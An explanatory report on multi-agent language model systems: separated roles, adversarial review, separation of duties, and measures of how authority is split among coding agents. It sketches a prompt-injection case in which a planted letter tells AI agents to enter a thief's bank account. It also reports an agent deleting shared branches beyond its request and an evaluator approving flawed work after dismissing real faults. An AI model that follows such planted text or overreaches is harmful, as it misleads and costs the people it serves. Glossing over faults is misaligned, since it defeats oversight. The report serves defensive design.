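# Multi-agent language model systems with separated roles and adversarial review

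## Background: agents, divided work and the argument for it

In a multi-agent language model system, several language models, or several copies of one model, work on a shared task. When the system separates roles, each agent has its own part of the work, information and permissions. For example, the agent that writes code may be unable to run it. Adversarial review adds an agent instructed to find reasons to reject another agent's work. Developers build such systems partly to get faster and better results. Dividing and reviewing the work could also make them safer, because an agent that holds part of a job should be able to do only part of the harm, and a second agent may catch the first one's mistakes.

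Banks and accountants divided duties among their clerks long before anyone did the same with language models. Using agents instead of clerks complicates this arrangement, because the agent that does the work and the agent that checks it may be the same model with different instructions, and one sentence planted in a document can be enough to divert either of them from its task.

### What an agent is

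A language model by itself takes in text and produces more text. It becomes an agent when software carries out what it writes and returns the result to the model. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (2025) defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". LLMs are large language models, and a tool is any program the model can call, such as a search engine, a mailbox or a database connection. Anthropic develops the Claude models and sells agents that run on them.

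In each turn of the loop, the model reads its instructions and what has happened so far, then writes a request to use a tool. The surrounding software runs the request and adds the result to the text the model reads on the next turn. This repeats until the model judges the task finished or stops to ask a person. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) gives the example of an expense claim. Claude reads the photographed receipts, works out the amounts and vendors, and files them. When the company's system flags a hotel bill as over the nightly limit, Claude may notice that it does not know the limit and ask whether to fetch the expenses policy, although nobody scripted those steps.

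A model's context is the text it reads at each turn, and its context window is the most text it can take in at once. Engineers measure the window in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The window serves as the agent's working memory. Models recall its contents less accurately as it fills, so space is scarce even before the agent reaches the limit. Anthropic attributes this partly to the models' design, in which every token can affect every other, so *n* tokens form *n*² pairs and 100,000 tokens form ten billion.

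For safety, it matters more that the user's instructions and the documents the agent fetches all enter the window as text. An attacker can therefore hide an instruction in an email or a web page, and the agent may obey it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Anthropic trains its models to recognise such text, monitors traffic for attacks and has outsiders test its systems, but still warns customers that these measures don't guarantee protection.

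The harness is the software that runs the loop. It starts the agent, runs the tools, manages the contents of the context window and passes messages between agents if there are several. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) uses the word in roughly this sense, though the company has also used it more narrowly for an agent's instructions and guardrails. The harness is ordinary code, and in a sound design the model can affect the outside world only through it. Testing an agent means testing a model and a harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) points out.

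An orchestrator is an agent that divides a task, hands the parts to other agents and combines their results. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (2024) described this pattern and a simple form of review, in which one model call produces a draft and another criticises it over repeated rounds. Typical uses were large code changes, searches and literary translation, and limiting damage had little to do with the design at that stage. A main attraction of helper agents was that they saved space in the orchestrator's context window. According to Anthropic, a helper starts with a clean context window, may use tens of thousands of tokens on a search, and often returns a summary of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. The drawback is that the orchestrator receives only what the summary contains. In a 2025 account of its own research system, Anthropic also described the method as a poor fit for work in which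 every agent needs the same context or the parts depend heavily on one another.

### Mistakes that take effect unread

A chatbot's wrong answer has no effect until someone acts on it, but an agent takes actions itself, so its mistake may take effect before anyone reads its output. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript, the record of everything the agent wrote and did, from the outcome, the state of things afterwards. For example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation.

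A vague request can lead an agent to issue an irreversible command, even without an attacker or a hidden goal. In a case that Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a body of code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, wrote a pattern to match them and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

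Errors also compound over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and never corrects a mistake completes 100 steps without error only about 37 per cent of the time. Real agents do better than this because they get some information about the actual state of the task from tool results and correct some of their mistakes.

The obvious remedy is to have a person approve each action, but in practice people approve nearly everything. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, puts the approval rate at 93 per cent. It also cites Anthropic's research on how people use its agents, which found that new users turn on full automatic approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, rising to over 40 per cent by their 750th session. This may not be carelessness, since an attentive person would also approve most requests if most were harmless. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises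 as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports from the same research that most actions were low-risk and reversible, and that experienced users interrupted more often when something looked unusual. But the rare irreversible action now has a fair chance of going through with nobody watching, and other agents might fill that gap.

### Separated duties before language models

Separation of duties is the rule that no single party may complete a sensitive operation alone. A familiar example is a cheque that needs two signatures. Businesses try to keep four functions apart: authorising a transaction, holding the asset, recording the transaction, and reconciling the records afterwards. Banks apply the rule through maker and checker, where one person enters a payment and another must confirm it before it goes through. The rule can also separate people by transaction rather than by job,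 so that the same clerk may prepare vouchers and issue cheques, as long as he never issues a cheque on a voucher he prepared.

In 1987 David Clark and David Wilson turned this sort of bookkeeping practice into a model for computer systems. Military policy put secrecy first, but a business mostly needs its records to be correct. In the Clark-Wilson model, a user may change a protected record only by running a program that somebody has certified to leave the records in a valid state. The system keeps a list of which user may run which program on which records, and whoever certifies a program may not run it. A program that takes in outside data must either turn any input into a valid record or reject it. Every program also writes a log from which an auditor can reconstruct what happened.

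*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight design principles for protecting stored information. One is least privilege, which says that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder recommended this mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to audit when somebody misuses a privilege. Another principle, which they credited to Roger Needham, is to build a lock that needs two keys and give the keys to different people or programs, as banks do with safe-deposit boxes, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust can open it. The protection against deception is relevant to agents because a document can mislead them. Saltzer and Schroeder also defined a principal as the entity to which a system grants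 permissions and which is therefore the unit of accountability. They made modest claims for their principles, which they thought served best as warnings.

They called the two-key rule "separation of privilege". The similar term "privilege separation" means something else, much closer to least privilege. *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) describes how to split OpenSSH, a program for logging in to distant computers, into two parts. The part that talks to the network starts with no special privileges and can access only an empty directory. When it needs a privileged operation, it must send a request to a small monitor program, which checks the request against a list of what is allowed at that stage of the login and shuts down if the request is not on the list. An attacker who takes over the network-facing part can therefore do little except send requests to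 the monitor. For instance, the attacker can request a digital signature but never receives the signing key.

This design blocked flaws in earlier versions of OpenSSH, including some discovered after the programmers built it. Provos and colleagues noted that an intruder could still attack the channel between the two parts and might use up the machine's resources.

### Drexler's open agencies

In *The Open Agency Model* (2023), Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford, proposed a division of roles for advanced AI. He drew the idea more from human organisations than from computer security, observing that every large undertaking has had different people to propose, judge and carry out its plans. He contrasted this with the "unitary agent" then usual in writing on AI risk. Such an agent has its own goals, makes its plans internally and carries them out itself, so people face a single powerful and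 possibly deceptive system.

In an open agency, people supply the goals as prompts. Several models generate rival plans, most of which are discarded. Separate critics compare the plans, and other agents carry out the chosen one in small steps, within a budget and a schedule. Independent monitoring guides revisions. Because a plan has to pass from one component to the next, it exists in a form that others can inspect. Drexler suggests rejecting plans that come with poor explanations.

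The sequel, *Role Architectures* (March 2023), added the conditions under which this might be safe. Roles should be episodic, meaning that each is a bounded job with designated inputs and a limited range of actions, and the model starts every job afresh. Drawing up a long-term plan can itself be a short job. Humans should choose among plans, with AI systems evaluating and explaining the options. Above all, little should depend on any one proposal, evaluation or action. An organisation could then take on ambitious work with models that "(only) usually do approximately what we want" and sometimes make serious mistakes.

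Making a model behave well in every situation the public can devise is very hard. Dividing the work is attractive because each agent only has to behave acceptably in one narrow job, which is much easier to achieve. Adding a role also takes little effort, since it may need only a new prompt.

Drexler's open agency model describes roles and relationships, and he writes that "division of labor does not imply division of competence", so one very capable model could fill every role. He means this to reassure readers that dividing the work doesn't reduce ability. But if the same model fills both roles, the proposer and the critic may have the same blind spots, and an agent whose role is defined only by a prompt has nothing else to keep it in that role. Some readers who commented on the essay raised other concerns, including that human decisions would make an open agency too slow.

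Practice has since moved away from one of these conditions and back towards another. The language models of early 2023 normally kept nothing from one conversation to the next. Agents now write notes for themselves, and Anthropic describes one that plays Pokémon for hours, loses its context, reads its notes and continues playing. *Role Architectures* had flagged this as a risk and recommended that stored information be readable enough for someone to audit. On human choice, Plan Mode in Anthropic's coding agent is closer to what Drexler had in mind than a stream of permission requests, because the agent shows its whole plan first and the user can edit or approve it before anything happens.

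### Containment and correction

Divided work can protect in two ways. Containment limits what a fault can do, whether or not anyone notices it. Correction finds the fault and removes it before it takes effect. The OpenSSH monitor provides containment because it refuses forbidden requests even if nobody has detected that an attacker has taken over the other part. A bank's checker provides correction by reading each payment and sending back any that are wrong. This depends on the checker, because the bank's computer can ensure only that every payment reaches the checker, not that the checker reads it.

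Suppose a company has to change the bank account numbers of 300 suppliers in its payment database, using letters the suppliers have sent. A single agent with access to the letters and the database could do this quickly. But it could also omit the condition that limits its command to those 300 suppliers, and overwrite the account number of every supplier in the database. Or one of the letters might contain an instruction telling AI agents to enter a thief's account number, and the agent might follow it. In either case, the next payment run would send money to the wrong accounts.

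Now suppose the company uses four agents. The planner reads the request and the letters, then sets out which records must change and in what order. A finance manager approves the plan. The maker turns the plan into a database script but has no connection to the live database. The reviewer gets the script, the request and the letters, and looks for reasons to reject the script. The executor holds the only password that can change the database, and runs what the reviewer has approved. The harness passes the documents from one agent to the next.

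Suppose the company also restricts the executor's database account so that it can change only the account-number field, and at most 300 records at a time. The script with the missing condition then fails even if no agent or person has noticed the omission, which is an example of containment. The same limit does not stop the thief's account number, because entering it is a permitted change to a single record. Stopping it requires correction, which means somebody has to notice that the number is wrong. A reviewer that compares the script with the poisoned letter may miss the error because the two may agree.

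### The argument in five premises

The case for expecting less damage from the four agents than from the one rests on five premises.

1. Work can be divided so that no agent holds all that a harmful act needs. In the example the maker writes scripts and has no password, while the executor has the password and writes no scripts. Some jobs may not split so neatly. A planner that the others follow without question may hold the whole danger by itself, and a second agent with the same password would spread the authority around without dividing it.

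2. The limits hold when an agent errs or when someone misleads it. A line in the executor's prompt that forbids it to touch other suppliers is a request to the model, and the model may fail to follow it. A database account that lacks the permission works the same way whatever the model has read.

3. Another agent notices the error, and the result changes. Noticing is only half of this. The reviewer may report the thief's account number and the maker may argue it out of the objection, or "fix" some other line.

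4. The reviewer's errors differ enough from the maker's. If both misread the request in the same way, the reviewer approves the mistake, and the finance manager now has two agents vouching for it.

5. The division does not create more error or harm than it stops. Four agents exchange plans, summaries and objections, and each exchange is a chance to drop a detail or to talk the maker out of a correct script. Anthropic advised developers in 2024 to add complexity only when it demonstrably improves outcomes, which for this premise means comparing the team with a single agent on the same work.

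Containment and correction depend on partly different premises. Containment needs the first two, so a company could still have good reason to keep the password from the maker even if its reviewer approved every script unread. Correction needs the third and fourth, and it matters most for errors within the limits, which containment does not prevent. The fifth applies to both, since even a limit that works perfectly can block legitimate changes or lead people to work around it.

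## What a role consists of

In the supplier example, the maker writes the script and the reviewer looks for faults in it. The maker works from the plan, while the reviewer reads the suppliers' letters. The executor runs the script only if the reviewer approves it, and the maker has no say in that decision. The maker judges the script by whether it works, and the reviewer by whether there is a reason to reject it.

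A role consists of a task, the information the agent sees, the authority it holds and its standard of judgement. Information means everything that enters the agent's context window. Authority covers what the agent can change with its tools and passwords, and what other agents or the harness must do because of its output. The standard of judgement is how the agent decides whether work is good enough, including which mistake it should prefer when in doubt. When a script involves bank details, for example, a reviewing agent should prefer rejecting a good script to passing a bad one.

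A developer can change one part of a role without changing the others. Showing the reviewer the planner's notes changes only its information, and giving it the database password changes only its authority. Letting it reject a script only for a proven fault, when any doubt used to be enough, changes only its standard.

Definitions in the technical literature are usually less detailed. Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, describe an agent by its underlying model, its prompt and its tools. The prompt sets both the task and the standard, the tools determine most of the authority, and the information depends on what the harness passes along. Weber (2026), in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*, defines an agent mainly by its prompt and treats the model as interchangeable in principle. That definition works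 well for describing software but less well for predicting damage, because two agents with the same prompt can do very different amounts of harm if only one of them has the password.

### Roles and personas

A persona is a character or profession described in a prompt, such as "You are a senior database engineer with twenty years of experience." It does not change which documents or systems the agent can access. Developers use personas hoping to get expert-quality output, and several groups have tested whether this works.

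Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, tested four families of models on 2,410 factual questions and found that adding a persona to the prompt did not improve accuracy. Accuracy rose significantly when they combined the results of the best persona for each question. But they could hardly predict which persona that would be, and their methods for choosing one often did no better than picking at random.

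An expert persona can make a model less accurate at factual recall. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, studied six models and reported 71.6 per cent accuracy on a broad multiple-choice exam with no persona, 68.0 per cent with a very short expert persona and 66.3 per cent with a long one. One small model solved a dice problem correctly without a persona but got it wrong when given a mathematician persona. However, a "Safety Monitor" persona raised the share of attacks that a model refused from 53.2 to 70.9 per cent on one test set. A persona can therefore shift an agent's standard of judgement, though the model still failed to refuse 29 per cent of these attacks.

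The comparison with the most recent models, *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026), used real requests in which users had assigned the model a profession, along with a second version of each that left the profession out. Both versions carried the same checkable conditions, such as a word limit, a forbidden keyword or a fixed closing phrase. With the persona, strict compliance fell by 17 to 30 percentage points in all eight models. Expert depth rose by almost 20 points in the four Qwen models and by about 8 in GPT-5.4, but didn't rise in Claude Sonnet 4.6. Answers with a persona also contained more unsupported statistics and names of institutions, largely because they were more elaborate. The fall in compliance is firmer evidence than the rise in depth, because a simple program checked the conditions, while a language model scored depth,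 in reasonable agreement with three human annotators.

This seems to contradict Hu and colleagues, who found that personas improved format-following. But they had a model give each answer an overall grade, and an answer can look well organised and still break the word limit. The effect of role prompts also depends on the kind of question. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) compared four ways of prompting across 1,140 open-ended questions and 38 expert roles. Role prompts did best on requests for advice and on questions in medicine and psychology, while plain prompts did better on explanations of finance, law, science and technology.

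None of these experiments tested a reviewer, so applying their results to one involves some guessing. Still, a reviewer needs to apply conditions exactly ("reject any script that does not limit the number of records"), and Ji and colleagues saw models drop exact conditions when they took on a profession. It seems safer to write out the condition and give the reviewer what it needs to check it than to describe the reviewer as meticulous.

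### The usual roles and what passes between them

Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in a survey of research on agentic reasoning, list the generic roles as coordinator, worker or executor, critic or evaluator, memory keeper and communication facilitator. In this report, the planner turns a request into steps or a specification, the maker produces the work, the reviewer judges it, and the executor carries out the action that affects the outside world. The memory keeper maintains logs and indexes for later jobs, and so decides part of what every other agent will read. The facilitator sets message formats and routes messages, a job that ordinary harness code does in many systems.

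The survey puts writing code and running it under the same role, which makes sense if the aim is to get the work finished. A system meant to limit damage should separate these two tasks first, as in the supplier example, where one agent has the script and another has the password.

In 2023, MetaGPT split software development among agents called product manager, architect and engineer, copying the job roles in a software firm. ChatDev, from the same year, had specialised agents work through requirements, coding and testing by talking to one another.

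The simplest arrangement is a pipeline, in which the developer fixes the order of the agents in advance and each agent's output goes into the next agent's prompt. The receiving agent gets the output but not the reasons behind it, unless someone wrote them down.

In an orchestrator-worker system, one model, the orchestrator, decides how to divide the job and writes each worker's instructions. According to the documentation for Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, the orchestrator normally passes a worker only a single piece of text, which must include any file path, error message or earlier decision the worker needs. Only the worker's final message comes back, and the orchestrator may summarise it before the user reads anything. Workers often cannot communicate with each other directly. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes a code review in which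 a security worker finds a login flaw that matters to the worker judging the architecture. The orchestrator has to recognise the connection and pass the finding on, and details often disappear after several such handoffs. In a common variant, the workers also send back feedback, and the orchestrator revises the plan and delegates again. Weber reports that in published case studies from one software platform, orchestrator-worker systems were among the most common arrangements in 2025, along with routers, which only pick a specialist for each request.

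In a maker-reviewer loop, the reviewer reads the maker's draft and returns a verdict with a list of faults. The loop ends when the reviewer accepts the draft or after a set number of rounds. A reviewer of customer emails might send one back because it lists a feature under the wrong price tier. The reviewer must also receive a standard to judge the draft against, since Anthropic warns that a reviewer told only to check whether the output is good will approve whatever it gets.

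Agents can also coordinate through a shared store that they all read and write. The orchestrator then does not have to relay information between them, but if every agent reads everything, the roles no longer differ in what they see.

Anthropic has advised against dividing agents by type of work. Its *Building multi-agent systems* (2026) reports an experiment in which a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer spent more tokens on coordination than on the work. The company recommends that the agent that writes a feature also write its tests, because it already knows the context. It makes an exception for a separate verifier, which needs the finished product, clear criteria and the tools to test it, but not the history of how it was built. This advice is reasonable for producing good software at low cost, but an agent that writes its own tests sets the standard for its own work, which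 an auditor would not allow. A developer who wants separated duties may have to accept losing some context.

### Anthropic's planner, generator and evaluator

Two months later, Prithvi Rajasekaran of Anthropic described a harness that did divide agents by type of work. He used a separate evaluator because agents tended to praise their own output confidently when asked to grade it, even when a person could see it was mediocre. The evaluator was also inclined to be generous, but he found it much easier to make the evaluator sceptical than to make an agent critical of its own work.

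In the initial work on web page design, the generator (the maker) and the evaluator (the reviewer) both received four criteria: design quality, originality, craft and functionality. Even the first drafts, before the evaluator had commented, were noticeably better than pages produced without the criteria. Criteria can evidently improve the output before a second agent applies them. They can also have side effects, as when the phrase "museum quality" pushed the designs towards one particular look.

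For whole applications, he added a planner that expanded a request of one to four sentences into a full product specification. He told it to be ambitious about features and to avoid technical detail, because a wrong detail in the specification would carry through to everything built on it. When he asked for a program for making retro video games, the planner specified 16 features across ten stages of work, called sprints.

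Before the generator wrote any code for a sprint, it and the evaluator agreed on a contract that set out what it would build and how to verify it. The generator proposed the contract, the evaluator checked it, and they revised it together, communicating through files. The contract for the third sprint, which covered the level editor, contained 27 criteria.

The generator then built the feature, assessed it and handed it to the evaluator. The evaluator used Playwright, a tool for controlling a web browser, to click through the running application as a user would. It also tested the program's interfaces and the state of its database. Each grading criterion had a minimum score. If the work fell below any minimum, the sprint failed and the generator went back to work with detailed feedback.

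This contract is odd in a system with separated duties, because the generator helps write the test it has to pass. The evaluator can object, and the specification limits what they can agree on, but an agent that pushed for an easy test or misunderstood the request could still shape the standard before the work began.

The evaluator's designer, Rajasekaran, had to correct it over several rounds. In early runs it found real problems, then dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work. It also tested superficially. Rajasekaran read its logs, looked for judgments he disagreed with and rewrote its prompt.

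Understanding Data's *Generator-Evaluator Harness Design* reports that a single agent made the game program in 20 minutes for $9, while the full harness took 6 hours and $200. In the single agent's version, the characters appeared on screen but did not respond to the controls. The harness produced a game that Rajasekaran could play, although he got stuck at a wall he couldn't jump over. This is one comparison on one request, and the harness used far more time and money, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the agents.

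Newer models made parts of the design unnecessary. An earlier harness cleared the context window and started a new agent between sessions, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 would wrap up its work early as it neared its apparent context limit. Opus 4.5 mostly didn't do this, so Anthropic dropped the resets. With Opus 4.6, Rajasekaran also removed the sprints and moved the evaluator to the end of the build. He kept the planner because the generator built a program with fewer features without it.

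The simplified harness built a music production program in about 4 hours for $124. The evaluator still found that the user couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button captured no sound. Rajasekaran concluded that an evaluator is worth its cost when the task is beyond what the model does reliably alone. Several generations of models have been released since, and they can probably do more tasks reliably alone. But his reasoning concerns product quality, and a stronger model is not a comparable reason to give the maker the executor's password.

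### Autonomous research agents

*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) describes a system in which the four parts are easier to tell apart. A research agent chooses a scientific question, carries out the study on a laptop and writes a paper. A critic comments on its candidate questions, and a reviewer later examines the first draft. A management agent starts the others and relays the review word for word, but gives no research advice.

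| Agent | Task | Information | Authority | Standard of judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research agent | Choose a question, do the study, write the paper | Instructions, the web, the critique and the review | Runs code, may spend $20 on calls to the critic, picks the question, submits the paper | Six checks on each question, and scores on seven scales |
| Critic | Criticise the top five questions once | Questions, outlines of methods and closest earlier work | None over the choice | Weaknesses of each question; its rankings carry no weight |
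| Reviewer | Re-run the study and review the draft | A copy of the draft and the records of the run | Runs the study's code on the copy; has no API keys | Whether the claims follow from the evidence and the plans came before the results |

The critic sees the five questions without the research agent's scores or ranking, so it doesn't know which one the research agent prefers and is less likely to be influenced by that preference. The reviewer is instructed to re-run the study without calling paid online services, in this case other AI models. It also has no API keys, which are the passwords for those services, so the instruction isn't the only safeguard. The research agent was less strictly separated from earlier runs. Its instructions forbade it to read their directories, but no access control enforced this.

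Over five runs, the critic made 119 points, and the research agent fully or partly adopted 89 of them. The critic's points never changed which question the agent chose, but in every run they changed how it compared or measured things. In a study of Swiss crops, the agent had planned to use the same map to calibrate its method and to check the results. The critique led it to use farmers' declarations, because the map's errors would have affected both steps.

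The reviewer made 40 findings, and the research agent adopted 29 fully and 11 partly. The most serious finding concerned a study that used satellite data to match wetlands. Scrambled data had produced changes as large as the real data. The research agent had written a rule for that case, but the draft's abstract reported a gain without applying it. The revised paper stated that the gain was not established. The reviewer did not check the final versions. Two other AI models judged them to be at or near the level of a research workshop, but those models did not have the first drafts to compare, and Fujimura made no runs without the critic or the reviewer. The counts therefore show how much the critic and the reviewer influenced the papers, but not how much they improved them.

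### Hard cases

Xu and colleagues argue that one model playing several roles in a single conversation, first planning, then writing, then reviewing what it wrote, can reproduce a team of agents that all use the same model. The model draws each message from a probability distribution *b*(· | *p*, *h*), where *p* is the prompt for the current role and *h* is the history so far. If the single conversation gives the model the same *p* and *h* at every step as the separate agents would receive, its transcripts have the same distribution as theirs. The proof requires that tools give the same result for the same input and that the choice of the next role depend only on the visible history and tool results. The model must also choose its words by a deterministic rule, or both versions must use the same random numbers. On seven sets of tasks, mostly with a small model from 2024, the single conversation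 performed about as well as the teams and cost less.

Xu and colleagues give every role the same *h*, which in practice is the whole conversation, so each role sees everything the earlier ones saw. In the supplier example, the reviewer would read the maker's excuses along with its script, and a sentence planted in a letter would still be in the context window when the executor's turn came. The harness could change the tools between turns, so the roles might differ in authority as well as in task and standard, but they would all have the same information.

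Some evidence suggests that this matters even when nobody is attacking the system. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) compares a model reviewing its work in a new session with one reviewing it again in the conversation that produced it. The new session did better, and there was no evidence that a second review in the original conversation improved on the first. The reviews in the two conditions also differed in language, which complicates the comparison. Under the four-part definition, roles that share a conversation are distinct but incompletely separated. That may be enough separation for drafting and revising an essay but too little for changing bank details.

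Two agents can easily end up with different prompts and identical tools by accident. In Anthropic's Agent SDK, a developer can restrict a worker to a list of tools, but if the developer leaves out the list, the worker gets every tool available to workers. An agent called "security reviewer" could then edit the code it was supposed to inspect. It would still count as a separate role because it would have its own task and standard, and perhaps its own information. But it would have the same authority as the maker, so separating the roles wouldn't restrict what it could do. The SDK can also start a worker with a copy of the orchestrator's whole conversation. If that worker also has the same tools, it differs only in its instructions, which is close to being just a persona.

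Some reviewers are advisory, meaning that the maker may ignore their advice. Fujimura's critic works this way, and in practice so does the reviewer, because the research agent decides what to do about a finding and then submits the paper. A binding review takes effect whether or not the maker agrees, as when Anthropic's evaluator fails a sprint. Weber describes guardrail agents that do no part of the task and only check other agents' inputs and outputs. They block or modify actions that break safety or access rules.

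Whether a reviewer's verdict is binding depends on what happens after a rejection. In Anthropic's sample code, the maker gets three attempts, and if all three are rejected, the program stops with an error and returns nothing. Anthropic's later guide also allows a system to return the best attempt with warnings when the rounds run out. In that case, work that never satisfied the reviewer still gets through unless the recipient acts on the warnings.

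An agent with advisory power still has a role and may be very useful, judging by the 89 adopted points. But its protection depends on the judgement of the agent it is supposed to correct. If that agent has misunderstood the request, it may reject the one objection that would have helped. A binding reviewer avoids this problem but can also block correct work. For an irreversible action, such as the change of account numbers, delaying a correct action will usually do less harm than allowing a wrong one.

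The first premise was that developers can divide work so that no agent holds everything a harmful act needs. They clearly can divide tasks, information and standards, but dividing authority is a separate decision, and neither the number of agents nor their titles shows whether anyone has made it. Fujimura's research agent could run code, spend money and submit the paper, and adding the other agents removed none of those powers. Tool lists do not fully show who has authority either, because they leave out the authority of a planner that other agents follow without question. In the supplier example, the premise holds only if the maker does not have the password and the finance manager reads the plan.

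## Who can do what: authority shared or copied

An agent without a password may be able to get another agent to use it, so titles and tool lists aren't enough to establish who holds authority in a team. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) starts with a result, such as a changed account number, and looks for every group of participants that could bring it about. This method can be used to test whether a team has divided its authority or only its work.

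### Counting who has to take part

Principals, in Saltzer and Schroeder's sense, are the people and agents that hold permissions. An outcome is a definite result, such as compensation arriving in a client's account. Requesting and approving the payment are steps towards that outcome, not outcomes themselves. A group of principals is sufficient if the system's rules let it bring about the outcome without anyone else. A sufficient group is a minimal sufficient coalition if losing any one member would make it insufficient.

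Chen and colleagues illustrate this with three banks. In bank A, a case handler deals with a client's claim but has no access to payments, so no coalition can pay the client. In bank B, the handler can use the payment system directly and can therefore pay the client alone, as a coalition of one. Bank C can do everything bank B can, but the handler can only request a payment and a payment reviewer can only approve it, so the smallest coalition that can pay the client consists of both.

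The framework has three measures, each based on a fixed list of outcomes. System Authority, *v*, is the share of the list that the system can bring about at all:

*v* = (outcomes that some group can bring about) ÷ (all outcomes on the list)

Authority Separation, *m*, is the average size of the smallest sufficient group. If *m*(*x*) is the size of that group for outcome *x*, then

*m* = average of *m*(*x*) over the outcomes that some group can bring about

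Principal Authority, *a*(*p*), measures how much one principal *p* can do. If *d*(*p*, *x*) is the size of the smallest minimal coalition for *x* that contains *p*, then

*a*(*p*) = average of 1/*d*(*p*, *x*) over all outcomes on the list

When *p* belongs to no minimal coalition for an outcome, 1/*d* counts as zero. A principal therefore scores 1 for an outcome it can bring about alone, 1/2 if it needs one partner, and 0 if its participation is never needed. If the payment is the only outcome listed, *v* is 0 in bank A and 1 in banks B and C. From bank B to bank C, *m* rises from 1 to 2 and the handler's score falls from 1 to 1/2.

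The smallest group means the smallest in any state that the settings allow. If an agent can act alone at even one moment in the week, *m*(*x*) is 1 for that outcome, however many signatures the agent usually collects. The definition is this strict because an attack or a mistake needs only one such moment.

### The payment-database team

Suppose the supplier example lists three outcomes: opening a supplier's letter, changing a supplier's account number, and deleting a supplier from the database. A single agent with the letters and an unlimited database password can do all three alone, so *v*, *m* and its own Principal Authority are all 1.

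In the team, only the planner and the reviewer can open the letters, and the executor's database account can only change account numbers. Nobody can delete a supplier, which reduces *v* to 2/3. The other measures depend on what makes the executor wait for the reviewer. If only a line in its prompt tells it to wait, the executor could write and run its own command, so the smallest group that can change an account number is the executor alone.

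Now suppose the database accepts a script only if the maker wrote it from a plan that the finance manager approved and the reviewer approved the script. Changing an account number then takes all five principals, and opening a letter still takes one, so *m* is (1 + 5) ÷ 2 = 3.

| | Single agent | Team, order set by prompts | Team, order enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| System Authority, *v* | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
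| Smallest group that can change an account number | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Authority Separation, *m* | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Principal Authority: single agent | 1 | – | – |
| Principal Authority: planner | – | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Principal Authority: finance manager | – | 0 | 0.07 |
| Principal Authority: maker | – | 0 | 0.07 |
| Principal Authority: reviewer | – | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Principal Authority: executor | – | 0.33 | 0.07 |

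The two versions of the team have the same members and titles, and they would probably produce the same transcript in ordinary use. But when only prompts set the order, the maker and the finance manager score zero because the executor doesn't need them. The reviewer scores 0.33 only because it can read letters.

An average can also obscure the outcome that matters most. The enforced team's *m* of 3 is the average of the five principals needed to produce a wrong account number and the one needed to leak a letter. If the leak would be worse for the company, the average overstates the protection against the more harmful outcome.

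### Thirteen configurations of three coding agents

Chen and colleagues studied Codex from OpenAI, Gemini CLI from Google and OpenCode, all of which can edit files and run commands on a user's computer. They listed 599 outcomes, from reading a protected file to replacing a credential and deploying an application. They examined the source code of specific versions and carried out the operations in test environments with synthetic data. They supplied the reviewers' approvals themselves, so the results show what each product permits when every reviewer agrees.

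| Configuration | Possible outcomes | Need one principal | Need two | Need three | *m* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, Ask for approval | 597 | 318 | 279 | 0 | 1.467 |
| Codex, Approve for me | 597 | 318 | 279 | 0 | 1.467 |
| Codex, Full Access | 599 | 599 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode, Build | 537 | 537 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode, Plan | 537 | 537 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| Gemini, Default | 552 | 79 | 473 | 0 | 1.857 |
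| Gemini, Default with model review | 552 | 11 | 68 | 473 | 2.837 |
| Gemini, Auto-edit | 552 | 170 | 382 | 0 | 1.692 |
| Gemini, Auto-edit with model review | 552 | 11 | 159 | 382 | 2.672 |
| Gemini, Yolo | 552 | 545 | 7 | 0 | 1.013 |
| Gemini, Yolo with model review | 552 | 11 | 534 | 7 | 1.993 |
| Gemini, Plan | 76 | 69 | 7 | 0 | 1.092 |
| Gemini, Plan with model review | 76 | 11 | 58 | 7 | 1.947 |

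Switching Codex to Full Access lets it bring about only two more outcomes. The larger change is that the main assistant can then bring about all of Codex's outcomes alone, up from 53 per cent in the two modes with approval. Full Access removes the second principal, which is the user in Ask for approval and another agent, called Guardian, in Approve for me.

The same 537 outcomes are possible in OpenCode's Plan and Build modes, and one agent can bring about each of them alone. Plan mode removes the main agent's ordinary tool for editing files, but the agent keeps the command line and can delegate to helpers that also have it. Gemini's Plan mode does remove the command line, and the number of possible outcomes drops from 552 to 76. Although the command line is a single entry on a tool list, an agent can use it to reach files, databases, network services and anything else its credentials allow.

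Gemini's model review has a second language model check nearly every action before it runs. In the default mode, this raises *m* from 1.857 to 2.837 without removing any possible outcomes. Only 11 outcomes finish before the review, and one principal can still produce each of them alone. In Yolo mode, which asks the user for almost nothing, model review raises *m* to 1.993. This is higher than the 1.857 for the default mode without model review, where the user has to confirm most outcomes. The count gives a model's approval the same weight as a person's.

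Reviewers can also hold authority. Codex's Guardian can run commands to inspect what it is judging, and it can produce 134 outcomes without the main assistant, 104 of them reads. Its Principal Authority is 0.457, almost twice the user's 0.233 in Ask for approval. A reviewer needs some access to check anything, but whoever grants that access should count it as part of what the team can do.

### Separation and replication

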